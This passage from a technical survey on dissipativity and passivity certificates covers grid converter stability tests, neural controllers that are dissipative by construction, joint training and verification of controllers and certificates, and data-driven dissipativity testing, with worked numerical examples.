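| IQC | A common multiplier, which each side then tests against privately |
| Small phase with small gain | Curves of gain and phase range against frequency |
| Scaled relative graph | A plane region at every frequency |
| Davis-Wielandt shell | A solid or surface at every frequency; for a single channel, this is the frequency response itself |

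In the last three tests, one side can publish its data and let the other check privately. For example, a grid operator could publish the network's curves, and each converter maker could report only whether its device passes.

The frequency-by-frequency tests assume linear subsystems. A ReLU controller can turn a sine wave into a mixture of frequencies, so a shortage of passivity cannot be attributed to a single frequency. An IQC can still describe such a controller because its integral covers all frequencies at once, but the multiplier must be valid for the nonlinear map. *Soft and Hard Scaled Relative Graphs for Nonlinear Feedback Stability* (2025) extends the graphs to nonlinear loops by comparing pairs of signals.

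With many devices, makers must coordinate their private checks. The phase test requires the phases of all devices at a given frequency to fit within a common 180-degree window, which no maker can verify alone. Huang and colleagues write that the grid is stable if every converter meets any of their conditions, but their formal result is stricter and requires all devices to pass the same test at each frequency. For example, suppose the network matrix H⁻¹ has 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it, and two devices have responses of −1.53 + 0.12j and −0.5j. The first device's phase stays within 180 degrees, and the second device passes the gain test. Yet H⁻¹ + G is singular, apart from rounding, so the grid can sustain an oscillation at that frequency.

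In their simulated nine-bus grid, neither gain nor phase was enough to certify the three converters between 15 and 53 Hz. The richer test, based on scaled relative graphs, cleared two of them and flagged the third, and the grid did oscillate. After the researchers slowed the third converter's phase-tracking loop, the converter passed and the oscillation died out.

Checking each converter separately also ignores how converters can stabilise one another. For example, grid-forming converters, which set the grid's voltage and frequency themselves, can stabilise converters that follow the grid. Huang and colleagues accounted for this on a 68-bus grid by moving four grid-forming converters into the network model. This made the test less conservative, but it requires the operator to know how those four converters respond at every frequency.

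## Neural networks that are dissipative by construction

A neural controller can be designed to have the required dissipativity property for any values of its weights. Training can then change the weights freely, and the finished network does not have to be checked with a solver. If a passivity index is instead computed only after training, it may be too weak for the intended loop.

### A monotone network

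A static network y = φ(u) with one input, one output and φ(0) = 0 is passive if φ is non-decreasing, because y then never has the opposite sign to u and u·y is never negative. The same argument applies to the difference between any two inputs and the corresponding difference in outputs, so the network is also equilibrium-independent passive. Non-negative weights and a non-decreasing activation function σ are enough to make φ non-decreasing, and subtracting the network's output at zero input ensures φ(0) = 0.

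With several channels, non-negative weights are no longer enough. The map y1 = u1 + 3·u2, y2 = u2 has only non-negative weights, but the input (1, −1) gives the output (−2, −1), and u·y = −1. A form that does work is

φ(u) = Wᵀ·[σ(W·u + b) − σ(b)]

Here uᵀφ(u) is a sum over the neurons, in which each term is the neuron's entry in W·u times the resulting change in its output. These two factors never have opposite signs because σ never decreases, so the network is passive for every W and b. But it cannot represent every passive map. For example, the map y1 = −u2, y2 = u1 is passive because u·y is always zero, but its Jacobian is not symmetric, while the Jacobian of φ always is.

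### Recurrent equilibrium networks

Recurrent equilibrium networks (RENs) extend this idea to networks with memory. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, write the network as a linear system in feedback with a set of activation functions:

x⁺ = A·x + B1·s + B2·u
v = C1·x + D11·s + D12·u
y = C2·x + D21·s + D22·u
s = σ(v)

Here x⁺ is the state one time step later, and v and s are the inputs and outputs of the neurons. The matrices hold the trainable weights. The network also has biases, which cancel out of the proof. Neurons can feed one another through D11. If D11 has nonzero entries only below its diagonal, a computer can evaluate the neurons one after another. Ordinary deep networks are a special case of this structure. For any other D11, the computer has to solve an equation for s at every step.

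The proof uses only one fact about the neurons, that the slope of σ lies between 0 and 1. Let Δ stand for the difference between two trajectories. The slope limits imply Δsi·(Δvi − Δsi) ≥ 0 for every neuron i. It is therefore enough to find a positive definite matrix P and positive numbers λi such that, with V(Δx) = ΔxᵀPΔx,

V(Δx⁺) − V(Δx) + 2·Σ λi·Δsi·(Δvi − Δsi) ≤ w(Δu, Δy)

for all Δx, Δs and Δu. Dropping the sum, which is never negative for the real network, leaves the incremental dissipation inequality in discrete time. Every term is quadratic, so the condition is a matrix inequality. For gain and passivity supply rates, its strict form also makes the network contracting, which means that trajectories with the same input converge exponentially.

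### Training without constraints

The inequality multiplies unknown weights by the unknown P and λi, so it is not convex in all of them together. Revay and colleagues multiply the state equation by an invertible matrix E and the neuron equation by Λ, the diagonal matrix of the λi. They then treat the products F = E·A, B = E·B1, C = Λ·C1 and D = Λ·D11 as the weights. For contraction alone, the condition becomes

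[ E + Eᵀ − N, −Cᵀ, Fᵀ ; −C, 2Λ − D − Dᵀ, Bᵀ ; F, B, N ] ≻ 0

where semicolons separate the rows and N is another unknown matrix, which gives P = EᵀN⁻¹E. This is an LMI. According to *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021), a tutorial, it also guarantees that the equation for s has a unique solution.

Solving an LMI at every training step is slow for large networks. Revay and colleagues avoid this by setting the LMI's whole block matrix equal to XᵀX + εI, where X is any matrix and ε is a small positive number, and recovering the weights from its blocks. The block matrix is positive definite for every X.

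A network with one state and no neurons shows how this works. The block matrix has the entries 2E − N, F and N. If XᵀX + εI has h1 and h3 on its diagonal and h2 off it, then N = h3, F = h2 and E = (h1 + h3)/2, so

A = F/E = 2·h2/(h1 + h3)

Positive definiteness means that h2² < h1·h3, and the geometric mean of h1 and h3 is never larger than their average. A therefore lies between −1 and 1, which is the condition for x⁺ = A·x to be stable. For instance, if X has rows (1, 3) and (0, 2), A is about 0.43. Gradient descent can change X freely, and the system remains stable.

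Enforcing a supply rate takes two more steps. The designer first uses a similar formula to choose D22, the direct path from input to output, and then adds terms to XᵀX that depend on the other weights. D22 can be zero for a gain bound but not for passivity. An input starts to increase the storage function within one time step, but without a direct path the output is still zero during that step, so the storage function would grow while the supply rate u·y was zero.

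### What the guarantee costs

Revay and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on vibration data from an F-16 fighter. Each model had to predict the readings of three accelerometers from the signal sent to a shaker on the wing. The models had about 118,000 parameters each and differed in the gain bound built into them:

| Gain bound | None | 100 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
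| Test error | 16.2% | 17.2% | 18.5% | 20.1% | 25.7% | 30.0% |
| Largest gain found by search | 91 | 61 | 45 | 37 | 17.5 | 8.8 |

Much of this loss probably comes from the bound itself rather than from how the network enforces it. The model without a bound amplified some input differences 91-fold, and if the aircraft responds that strongly, no model with a gain of 10 can fit it well. The models with tight bounds also reached most of the gain they were allowed. Contraction alone did not visibly reduce accuracy, since the model without a gain bound did slightly better than an LSTM, a standard recurrent network.

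The enforcement method can also reduce accuracy. An earlier construction without D11 also guaranteed contraction, but its error was 24% instead of 16%. RENs include every stable linear system that has the chosen property, but they leave out any nonlinear system whose proof needs a non-quadratic storage function. They also leave out integrators, because the effect of an integrator's initial state never decays. This excludes the common proportional-integral controller, which is passive but contains an integrator.

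### Other constructions

Port-Hamiltonian networks start from the stored energy. A neural network supplies a non-negative energy function H(x), and the dynamics are

dx/dt = (K − Kᵀ − L·Lᵀ)·∇H(x) + G·u,  y = Gᵀ·∇H(x)

The part K − Kᵀ moves energy around without changing the total, and L·Lᵀ removes it. The stored energy therefore changes at the rate dH/dt = u·y − |Lᵀ∇H|², so the network is passive for every K, L and G. The lag is an example, with H = x²/(2k), K = 0, L = √k and G = k.

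H does not have to be quadratic, which is an advantage over RENs. But this passivity is not automatically equilibrium-independent, and if H has two local minima, the controller can come to rest at either. The proof also assumes continuous time, and discretization can add energy. For example, forward Euler with step length h multiplies the energy of a lossless oscillator of frequency 1 by 1 + h² at every step.

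Xu and Sivaranjani (2023), in *Learning Dissipative Neural Dynamical Systems*, impose dissipativity after training. They train a model of a plant without constraints, find the smallest change to the weights that satisfies a matrix inequality, and then retrain only the biases, which do not appear in the inequality. They tested this on a Duffing oscillator, a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. The unconstrained model fitted the data closely but failed the passivity test. A change of size 1.44 to its 128 weights made it pass, and retraining the biases restored the fit.

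However, their definition has no storage function and applies the supply rate to differences at every instant. Their output is the state itself, so two different states with the same input would have to satisfy −ε·|Δy|² ≥ 0, which is impossible. The experiment therefore illustrates the procedure but does not establish passivity in the usual sense.

Two models from September 2026 keep a storage function and are dissipative by construction. Both describe plants, not controllers. The recurrent model, from Luong and Moon's *Data-driven discrete-time deep neural network-based modeling for dissipative systems* (2026), uses the XᵀX method and then makes Λ large enough to satisfy the inequality. It covers a narrower set of networks than RENs do because it uses one λ for all neurons, while RENs allow a different one for each.

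In the paper's tests on a mass-spring-damper and a two-joint robot arm, the dissipative model had a lower average error than an ordinary recurrent network in all eight comparisons. The constraint helped because the real systems are dissipative, so it ruled out wrong models. Results were mixed against a physics-informed network, whose training pushes it towards the known equations of motion. For the arm with noise-free data, the dissipative model's error was 0.76 × 10⁻⁴ with 400 training samples, compared with 0.91 × 10⁻⁴ for the physics-informed network, but with 200 samples the errors were 2.10 × 10⁻⁴ and 0.56 × 10⁻⁴. The paper's text nevertheless describes the dissipative model's errors as lower throughout.

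The other model, in *Learning Dissipative Dynamics with Dissipativity-by-Construction Discrete-Time Neural Networks* (Luong and Moon, 2026), computes the next state with a deep feedforward network. Its constraints rule out layer normalisation, a standard aid to training deep networks, so Luong and Moon added connections that carry each layer's input forward unchanged. The computation required for each training step grows with the cube of the number of neurons.

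### The plant needs the matching property

A dissipative controller does not by itself guarantee that the loop is stable. For example, training a passive network could produce a lag with k = 3. If the plant consists of two more such lags in series, the loop is the ring of three, and its oscillations grow at a rate of 0.5.

Sometimes the plant's passivity, the other half of the proof, follows from physics. For example, a damped mass on a spring is passive from force to velocity for all positive values of its mass, stiffness and damping, so errors in these values cannot invalidate the proof.

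In *Dissipative Imitation Learning for Robust Dynamic Output Feedback*, Strong, LoCicero and Bridgeman (2022) fitted a controller to an expert's demonstrated actions, subject to an LMI that makes the controller passive or dissipative with respect to another chosen supply rate. The learned controller has this property even if the expert would have destabilised the plant. They applied the method to two systems with uncertain parameters and studied a chain of masses joined by springs and dampers.

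These controllers are linear. The 2022 method fixes the part that estimates the plant's state and learns only the output matrix, which keeps the problem convex. In *Dissipative Imitation Learning for Discrete Dynamic Output Feedback Control* (2023), the same researchers learned the whole controller from a small set of input-output recordings. The learned controller kept two test plants stable, while a neural controller and an unconstrained linear one often failed to.

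Sampling can remove the plant's passivity. Suppose a computer updates the input of a lag every 0.1 time units and reads the output just before each update. The sampled lag has no direct path from input to output, so it cannot be passive. Its index ν is about −0.05·k, so the controller needs an output index ρ above 0.05·k.

### Neural controllers for a network that changes

A good model of the plant can replace the matching property. *Distributed Performance Boosting through Neural Control for Plug-and-Play Networks* (Saccani, Massai and Ferrari-Trecate, 2026) starts from a network that local controllers already stabilise and adds neural controllers to improve its performance. The added controllers must keep the network stable during training and when someone adds or removes a subsystem.

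The neural layer compares the measured state with a model's prediction F(x,u). The difference, r = x − F(x,u), is the input to an operator R, a network with memory whose output u is added to the existing control signals. Suppose the stabilised plant is x⁺ = 0.9·x + 0.1·u + d, where d is a disturbance. A controller that knows both coefficients can subtract 0.9·x + 0.1·u from the next measured state, which leaves d. Because this removes the effect of u, R reacts only to outside disturbances and creates no new feedback loop. Any R with a finite gain then keeps the closed loop stable.

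If the model is wrong, some of the controller's own effect remains in r and the loop returns. It is still stable if

γΔ·(γF + 1)·γR < 1

where γΔ is the gain of the model error, γF the gain of the stabilised plant and γR the gain of R.

R consists of one local network per subsystem, each with an input pi, an output zi and a built-in gain bound γi. In the experiment these are RENs. Neighbours exchange their outputs, so the local networks form loops of their own and separate bounds are not enough. The network gain certificate requires weights αi ≥ 0 such that

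Σ αi·(γi²·|pi|² − |zi|²) ≤ γR²·|r|² − |u|²

for all r and all zi, with the connections determining pi and u. This is the weighted sum of supply rates again, with the target gain of the whole on the right.

Saccani and colleagues also remove this constraint from training. Take the simple case where every input of a local network receives one component of r and every output is one component of u. Let out_i be the largest sum of absolute connection weights leaving any output of network i, and in_i the largest sum entering any of its inputs. The certificate holds if

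αi > 1 + out_i  and  αi·γi² < γR²/(1 + in_i·γR²)

Training adjusts unconstrained parameters, and fixed formulas convert them to values within these limits. In an example with two local networks and γR = 1, this method allows gains of 0.37 and 0.38. A second method, which uses the norm of the whole connection matrix, allows gains of 0.46 for both but needs information from the entire network.

When a subsystem joins or leaves, the sums change only for that subsystem and its direct neighbours. These subsystems recompute αi and γi and rebuild their RENs with the new gain bounds, without retraining, and all other neural controllers stay the same. With the second method, every subsystem generally has to update, unless the designers have prepared a common bound for all expected configurations.

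The test was a simulated direct-current microgrid of five generation units. Each local network had six states and six neurons, and γR was 25. Unit 6 joined at 4 seconds, with links to units 1 and 5, so only units 1, 5 and 6 needed new gain bounds. A load increased at 8 seconds, and unit 3 left at 12 seconds, which affected units 1 and 4. The table shows the reductions over the following 0.4 seconds, compared with the existing controllers alone:

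| Event | Peak voltage deviation | Integrated squared voltage error |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 6 joins | −60.1% | −15.3% |
| Load increases | −59.1% | −76.1% |
| Unit 3 leaves | −56.4% | −72.4% |

These gains are large, but the training had included several expected configurations and the units that might join. The results also include no comparison with an unconstrained neural controller, so they do not show how much enforcing the certificate reduced performance.

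The safety margin against model error looks wide. The largest values found were γF = 14.26 and γΔ = 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, which give a product of about 0.0085. (The paper prints γR = 10 at this point, but the result matches the 25 used in the simulations.) These bounds hold only while every voltage stays within 10 V of its reference. Training penalised larger deviations and none occurred in the simulations, but this does not prove that none can.

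A unit whose equations are unknown would undermine both of the method's main assumptions. Its neighbours could not predict its effect on them, and γΔ would be unknown. The existing controllers must also keep the network stable after every accepted change. In the microgrid, the stability proof depends on the loads. Part of each load draws constant power and acts like a negative resistance, so the resistive part has to be large enough to outweigh it. Someone has to check this for each new unit before it connects, and the neural layer cannot.

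## Training a controller and its certificate together, then checking both

Passivity at the controller's terminals is of limited use to someone who interacts with the system elsewhere. A person who pushes a robot arm touches the arm, not the wires between its controller and its motors, so they are affected by how the arm and controller together respond at the point of contact. A manufacturer with a model of the arm can design the controller so that the pair has the required property there.

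### Dissipativity at the outer port

Let d be the signal that enters the closed loop from outside and z the signal it sends back. The control input u and the measurement y stay inside. The closed loop is dissipative at this port if it satisfies the usual dissipation inequality with the supply rate w(d,z) and a storage function V of the plant's and controller's combined state x. For example, take the unstable plant dx/dt = x + u + d with z = x, and the control law u = −c·x. The closed loop is

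dx/dt = −(c − 1)·x + d

and its gain from d to z is 1/(c − 1). With c = 1.1, the loop is stable alone but has a gain of 10, so a counterpart that returns d = 0.2·z makes it unstable. With c = 3, the gain is 0.5, and every counterpart with a gain below 2 is safe. Both control laws are passive, so the controller's passivity does not tell the outsider which loop is safer.

The outsider needs only the port inequality and can add it to the counterpart's inequality without knowing the plant or the controller. Huang and colleagues write that an owner who later changes a part needs only a new local certificate and an updated check of the connections. The maker knows both the plant and the controller, so can let V depend jointly on their states. This matters when a linear plant is unstable and the controller's output depends only on its internal state, because a sum of separate quadratic functions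 cannot certify such a loop.

### Alternating reward and projection

Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, train a recurrent network for reward under the hard constraint that the closed loop is dissipative. They write the plant as a linear system connected to a block that holds its nonlinear and uncertain parts, and they write the network in the same way, with its activation functions as the block. Let v be the inputs of all these blocks and q their outputs. The condition is

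dV/dt + [v; q]ᵀM[v; q] ≤ w(d,z)

where M describes what is known about the blocks, such as a bound on their slope or gain. As in the proof for recurrent equilibrium networks, dropping the middle term, whose integral is never negative, leaves the dissipation inequality, and V = xᵀPx turns the condition into a matrix inequality.

That inequality is again not convex in P and the controller weights together. A change of variables from linear control theory turns it into an LMI, and the paper proves that this step loses nothing if the controller has as many states as the plant. Training then repeats four steps:

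1. A reinforcement learning step changes the weights to increase the reward.
2. A solver looks for a storage function that certifies the new controller. If it finds one, training returns to step 1.
3. Otherwise, the solver finds a nearby point in the transformed variables that satisfies the LMI, and takes the storage function from it.
4. With that storage function fixed, the solver finds the certified controller closest to the one from step 1.

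In the example above, a gain limit of 0.5 requires c ≥ 3. If the reward favours low effort and a training step lowers c from 3.1 to 2.8, the projection raises it to 3.

The first test was a pendulum balanced upright, with two plant states, two controller states and 16 neurons. The supply rate was zero, so the constraint required only stability. The reward penalised only control effort, and two unconstrained networks learned to do nothing and let the pendulum fall. The constrained network stabilised it with about a tenth of the penalty incurred by a linear controller with the same guarantee. The proof uses a bound on the sine function that holds for angles up to ±π, so it covers only trajectories that stay in that range.

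The second test was a flexible rod on a cart. Training used a four-state flexible model, while the proof used a two-state rigid model plus an unknown block of gain at most 0.1 to cover the difference. The certified gain from a force on the cart to the rigid model's state was reported as 0.99, though the printed supply rate, 0.99·|d|² − |z|², gives √0.99, or about 0.995. The constrained network earned nearly as much reward as the same network without the constraint, and clearly more than the linear controller.

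The computation in steps 3 and 4 grows with the sixth power of the combined number of plant states and neurons, so doubling that number multiplies the computation by 64. The paper gives these operation counts but no running times. Larger networks also trained less reliably. On the pendulum, going from 16 to 32 neurons raised the average cost from 0.05 to 0.27 of the maximum.

Junnarkar and colleagues also tried replacing the projections with a penalty for violating the matrix inequality. This worked on the pendulum. On the cart, however, when the penalty was strong enough to produce a certifiable controller, that controller achieved about a quarter of the reward.

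### Deriving the controller from a learned supply rate

Wang, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Controllers with Optimality and Stability Guarantees Using Input-Output Dissipativity*, start from the plant without a controller. They train neural networks for a storage function V and for the matrices Q, S and R, which may all depend on the state, so that

dV/dt ≤ xᵀQx + 2xᵀSu + uᵀRu

for every state in a given box and every control input. R must be positive definite. The control law u = −R⁻¹Sᵀx makes the right-hand side as small as possible, and the result is −xᵀΓx, where Γ = SR⁻¹Sᵀ − Q. If training also makes Γ positive definite, V falls along every trajectory inside the box.

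For the plant dx/dt = x + u, one valid choice is V = ½x² with the supply rate x² + x·u + u²/6. The supply rate is smallest at u = −3x, where it equals −0.5·x². This is again the control law with c = 3.

Checking every control input as well as every state would need many more samples, and nobody knows in advance how large the inputs will be. Wang and colleagues therefore rewrite the inequality as a matrix condition that depends only on the state x. Training alternates with a gradient search for violations, and the satisfiability solver dReal makes the final check.

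The control law is also optimal for a cost that depends on the learned functions, and an extra training term moves that cost closer to one the user chooses. For a pendulum with angles up to ±π and speeds up to ±2 rad/s, the average cost was 37.8, compared with 119.7 for a controller trained with a neural Lyapunov function. For the four-state rod on a cart, with every state within ±0.1, the cost was 361, compared with 3,191. A controller trained only to minimise the cost achieved 284 on the cart but had no stability guarantee. The paper does not report running times.

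The paper certifies stability, not dissipativity at an outer port, but its inequality contains more than that. If an outside signal d adds to the control input, completing the square gives

dV/dt ≤ dᵀR·d − xᵀΓx

If R is at most r and xᵀΓx is at least δ·|x|² throughout the region, the gain from d to the state is at most √(r/δ). In the example this bound is 0.58, close to the true gain of 0.5. A maker could therefore extract a port certificate from the trained functions, as long as d cannot push the state out of the box.

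The control law also stabilises any other plant that satisfies the same inequality. This could help with an opaque plant, but someone would have to establish the inequality without a model.

### Training against counterexamples

The matrix inequality of the 2024 method replaces known functions, such as the sine in the pendulum's equation, with bounds on them. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, use such bounds only for parts that really are unknown, and check the known equations directly. They work in discrete time, where x⁺ is the next state. The region is the set of states with V(x) ≤ ρ, and outside signals may have a size of at most d̄. For every state in the region, every permitted d and everything the unknown part could do, they require

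V(x⁺) ≤ ρ  and  V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ w(d,z)

The first inequality ensures that if one state is in the region, the next one is too, so a trajectory that starts in the region stays in it. The second inequality then holds at every step, and summing it over the steps gives dissipativity.

The storage function V is xᵀPx multiplied by a factor that a neural network can vary within fixed positive limits, so V is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere for any network weights. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) also builds positivity into the network, so its mixed-integer solver has fewer conditions to check.

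Training starts from a controller and a matrix P found with an LMI. In each round, a gradient search looks for states and disturbances that violate the two inequalities, and training penalises the worst violations found, along with any at random samples. Another loss term favours a larger region. When the search finds no violations for several rounds, the method simulates trajectories from further out and enlarges the training box to include those that converge. Training ends when the box stops growing, and a verifier then searches for the largest ρ it can prove.

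### What α,β-CROWN proves

The verifier, α,β-CROWN, tries to prove that a function F is positive everywhere in a box. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. The program bounds each nonlinear operation above and below by linear functions, then combines these bounds, from the output back to the input, into one linear lower bound on F. Because this bound is linear, its minimum over the box is easy to compute. If the minimum is positive, the proof is complete. Otherwise the program splits the box and tries again, because the bounds are tighter on smaller boxes.

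The function F(x) = max(0, x) − 0.5x + 0.2 has a minimum of 0.2 for x between −1 and 1. To prove that F is positive, we can replace max(0, x) with a line αx, which never lies above it if the slope α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0, the resulting lower bound on F falls to −0.3 at x = 1, which is too low to prove the result. Splitting the interval at zero gives the exact minimum, because max(0, x) is linear on each half. Choosing α = 0.5 also gives the exact minimum, without a split. The α in α,β-CROWN refers to optimising such slopes, and the β refers to extra variables the program uses when it splits individual neurons into active and inactive cases.

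The program returns "verified", "falsified" with a counterexample, or "unknown" if it runs out of time. A graphics processor can check tens of thousands of small boxes at once. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the program found a counterexample in all 50 cases of a benchmark that tests for false proofs.

The region V(x) ≤ ρ is not a box, so the user encloses it in one and uses the program to prove that, at every point in the box, V(x) > ρ or both inequalities hold. If the inequalities had to hold throughout the box, the check would often fail even when the certificate is valid.

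Junnarkar and colleagues tested a pendulum with two plant states, two controller states and eight neurons. One experiment certified a gain of 100 from an outside torque of at most 0.075 Nm to the pendulum's state. The other certified stability when an unknown part adds up to 25% to the motor's torque or removes as much. The table gives the certified area, in rad·rad/s, and the total computing time:

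| Method | Area, gain bound | Minutes | Area, uncertain motor | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMI | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| α,β-CROWN, before training | 8.2 | 9 | 6.0 | 21 |
| Training V only | 10.8 | 36 | 7.1 | 106 |
| Training V and the controller | 12.5 | 32 | 8.1 | 115 |

Most of the improvement comes from the verifier. For the same controller and storage function, direct checking certified an area 51 times as large as the LMI did, and training then enlarged that area by about half. In the gain experiment, the gradient search found no counterexamples up to an area of 13.1, so the verifier missed at most about 5% of the possible region.

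Several gaps separate these results from a guarantee for a real pendulum:

- The proof is for equations discretised with Euler's method at steps of 0.01 seconds.
- The areas count every angle and speed for which some controller state lies in the region, so the controller may have to start in a particular state.
- The check leaves out a ball of radius about 0.03 around the origin. A trajectory that settles there can stay indefinitely, and small violations could add up, so the gain bound needs a separate proof near the origin.
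- The method finds the box around the region from sampled states plus a margin. If the samples miss part of the region, the verifier never checks it. The condition given by Li and colleagues avoids this by also requiring the next state to lie in the box.

Rounding is also a problem. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose behaviour depends on the order and precision of the computer's arithmetic, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them.

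The computing time also depends on how the controller was trained. Li and colleagues recommend training directly on the verifier's bounds instead of on counterexamples. For a drone moving in two dimensions, this produced a model that took a fifth of the time to verify.

### From one verified loop to an interconnection

A regional certificate no longer applies once another subsystem pushes the state out of the region. For example, the state of the earlier subsystem dx1/dt = −x1 + x1³ + d, with z = x1, stays within ±0.5 if it starts there and |d| is at most 0.375. Its gain in that range is at most 1.33. If this subsystem is connected in negative feedback to a lag with a gain of 0.5, the product of the gains is at most 0.67, so the small-gain condition holds. But if x1 starts at zero and the lag's state starts at 4, the lag pushes x1 past −1 within about 0.3 time units, and x1 then diverges.

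A gain bound on the counterpart cannot rule this out. It limits the total squared output, which still allows a short, high peak, and it also allows for energy stored at the start. As with local passivity indices, the owners therefore have to exchange limits on the signals themselves. Suppose each loop i accepts inputs up to d̄i, and its output depends only on its state and never exceeds z̄i inside its region. With external signals e1 and e2, both states stay in their regions if they start there and

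|e1| + z̄2 ≤ d̄1  and  |e2| + z̄1 ≤ d̄2

If both states are inside, both inputs are within their limits, so both next states are inside too. The owners can then add the two dissipation inequalities as usual.

Li and colleagues give a condition on how large d̄ can be. If V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + ψ(d) throughout the region, and the next state stays in the box, then the state remains in the region as long as ψ(d) ≤ κ·ρ. So a loop that recovers slowly, with a small κ, tolerates only weak signals.

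The pendulum certificate is of little use for connecting the pendulum to other systems. With a gain of 100, the small-gain condition holds only if the other system has a gain below 0.01. A spring that pulls the pendulum upright would need a stiffness below 0.01 Nm/rad, about 1.4% of the rate at which gravity's torque grows as the pendulum leaves the vertical. The experiment fixed the gain at 100 and maximised the area. For the same controller and storage function, a lower gain could only reduce that area.

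The uncertain motor in the second experiment could represent an opaque counterpart. Its output is at most a quarter of the commanded torque at every instant, so with the motor's torque limit of 0.75 Nm, it never exceeds 0.19 Nm. But a bound that holds at every instant excludes most counterparts with memory, such as a lag, which still has an output after its input has returned to zero. The method of Wei and colleagues has the same problem because it limits disturbances according to the current state. The 2024 method can handle memory because its constraints may apply to integrals over time, though this assumes that the unknown part starts at rest.

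A cruder certificate that holds far from the equilibrium can sometimes replace the signal limits. *A Region-Dependent Gain Condition for Asymptotic Stability* (2015) checks the small-gain condition separately near the equilibrium and away from it. According to *Interconnecting a System Having a Single Input-to-State Gain With a System* (2015), the check away from the equilibrium can show that every trajectory reaches a bounded set. If the local region of attraction contains that set, the equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable.

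If the counterpart's owner does not guarantee a limit on the signal it sends, the engineer can clip that signal at ±d̄, provided it is a message and not a physical force. In the example, clipping the lag's output at ±0.375 prevents the escape. Clipping never increases a gain, so the small-gain proof still holds, but a passivity proof may fail. For example, the map y1 = −u2, y2 = u1 is passive, but with its outputs clipped at ±1, the input (10, 0.5) produces (−0.5, 1). Then u·y = −4.5, so the clipped map is not passive.

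## Testing a black box for dissipativity from data

Clipping limits the size of the signals an opaque counterpart sends, but a small-gain or passivity proof also needs a property of the counterpart itself. If the supplier doesn't promise one, the engineer can record the counterpart's inputs and outputs and try to establish one from the data. A single recording can be enough to disprove the property, but proving it always requires a further assumption, such as that the counterpart is linear and has limited memory.

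### Finding a violation

If a dissipative subsystem starts with an empty store, the running sum of its supply rate w can never become negative. A recording in which the sum does become negative disproves the property, whatever the box contains. For example, take a sampled lag that follows

y(k+1) = 0.5·y(k) + u(k)

When the sampled lag starts from rest and receives the inputs 1 and −1, it outputs 0 and 1, so the sum of u·y is −1. These two samples prove that the lag is not passive.

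If a subsystem does not start from rest, the net energy it gives out may only be stored energy, as with a charged capacitor. Repeating the input shows whether it is, because a finite store eventually runs out. When a sine wave of amplitude 1 at ω = 2 drives the earlier device of two lags in series, the device gives out an average of 0.06 units of energy per time unit, so the total soon exceeds any plausible initial store.

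A tester can also search for bad inputs. *Verifying dissipativity properties from noise-corrupted input-state data* (Koch, Berberich and Allgöwer, 2020) describes iterative methods that apply inputs to a linear subsystem and approach its true gain or passivity index. These methods need repeated access to the device, and each measured gain is only a lower bound on the true gain. Similarly, engineers who scan a proprietary converter model frequency by frequency can miss worse behavior between the frequencies they scan.

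### What one recording of a linear subsystem contains

If a subsystem is linear and time-invariant, the sum of any two of its trajectories is also a trajectory, so a recording also shows how the subsystem responds to some inputs that were not recorded. In 2005 Willems, Rapisarda, Markovsky and De Moor proved how far this extends, in a result that control theorists call the fundamental lemma.

If the input varied enough during a recording, the windows of L consecutive samples that the subsystem can produce are exactly the weighted sums of the recorded windows of that length. The input varied enough if the matrix whose columns are its windows of length n + L, called a Hankel matrix, has linearly independent rows, where n is the number of state variables. Such an input is called persistently exciting of order n + L. With m inputs, this takes at least (m + 1)(n + L) − 1 samples, according to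 Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Control-Oriented System Identification*.

For the sampled lag and windows of two samples, the minimum is five. The input 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 is rich enough, and from rest it produces the output 0, 0, 0, 1, 0.5. Three of the recorded windows are:

| Window | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| C | 0, 0 | 1, 0.5 |

Suppose we want the response to the inputs 3 and −2 when the first output is 4. The combination −2·A + 3·B + 4·C has these inputs and this first output, and its second output is 5. We found this value without using the lag's equation, which also gives 5.

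The lemma leads directly to a test over a finite horizon. Keep only the combinations that start from rest, which here means leaving out C. For a·A + b·B, the total of the gain supply rate is

γ²·(a² + b²) − b²

This is non-negative for all a and b if γ is at least 1. But the lag's true gain is 2, because under a constant input the output settles at twice the input. A two-sample window is too short to show this. Three-sample windows give a gain of 1.28, and ten-sample windows give 1.85.

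Underestimating the gain can make an unstable loop appear stable. For example, if the lag is connected in positive feedback with a second system y2 = 0.6·u2, the three-sample gain gives a loop product of 0.77, so the small-gain condition seems to hold. But the loop follows y(k+1) = 1.1·y(k), so it diverges.

### From a finite horizon to all time

Koch, Berberich and Allgöwer (2020), in *Provably robust verification of dissipativity properties from data*, avoid the horizon by looking for a storage function. They then only have to show that the dissipation inequality holds for every possible single step. Put the recorded states in the columns of a matrix X, the states one step later in X⁺, the inputs in U and the outputs in Y. The test is to find a matrix P with no negative eigenvalue such that

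(X⁺)ᵀPX⁺ − XᵀPX − YᵀQY − YᵀSU − UᵀSᵀY − UᵀRU ⪯ 0

This condition is an LMI in P. Each diagonal entry gives the dissipation inequality at one recorded step. The full matrix condition is stronger because it requires the inequality for every weighted sum of recorded steps. If these sums include every possible step, the subsystem is dissipative.

In the five-sample recording of the lag, two steps are enough: from x = 0 with u = 1 to x = 1, and from x = 1 with u = 0 to x = 0.5. For a gain of at most γ and a single number p in place of P, the condition is

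[ p − γ², 0.5·p ; 0.5·p, 1 − 0.75·p ] ⪯ 0

The smallest possible γ, with p = 2, is 2, the true gain for all time. If we checked only the diagonal entries, γ = 1.2 would pass.

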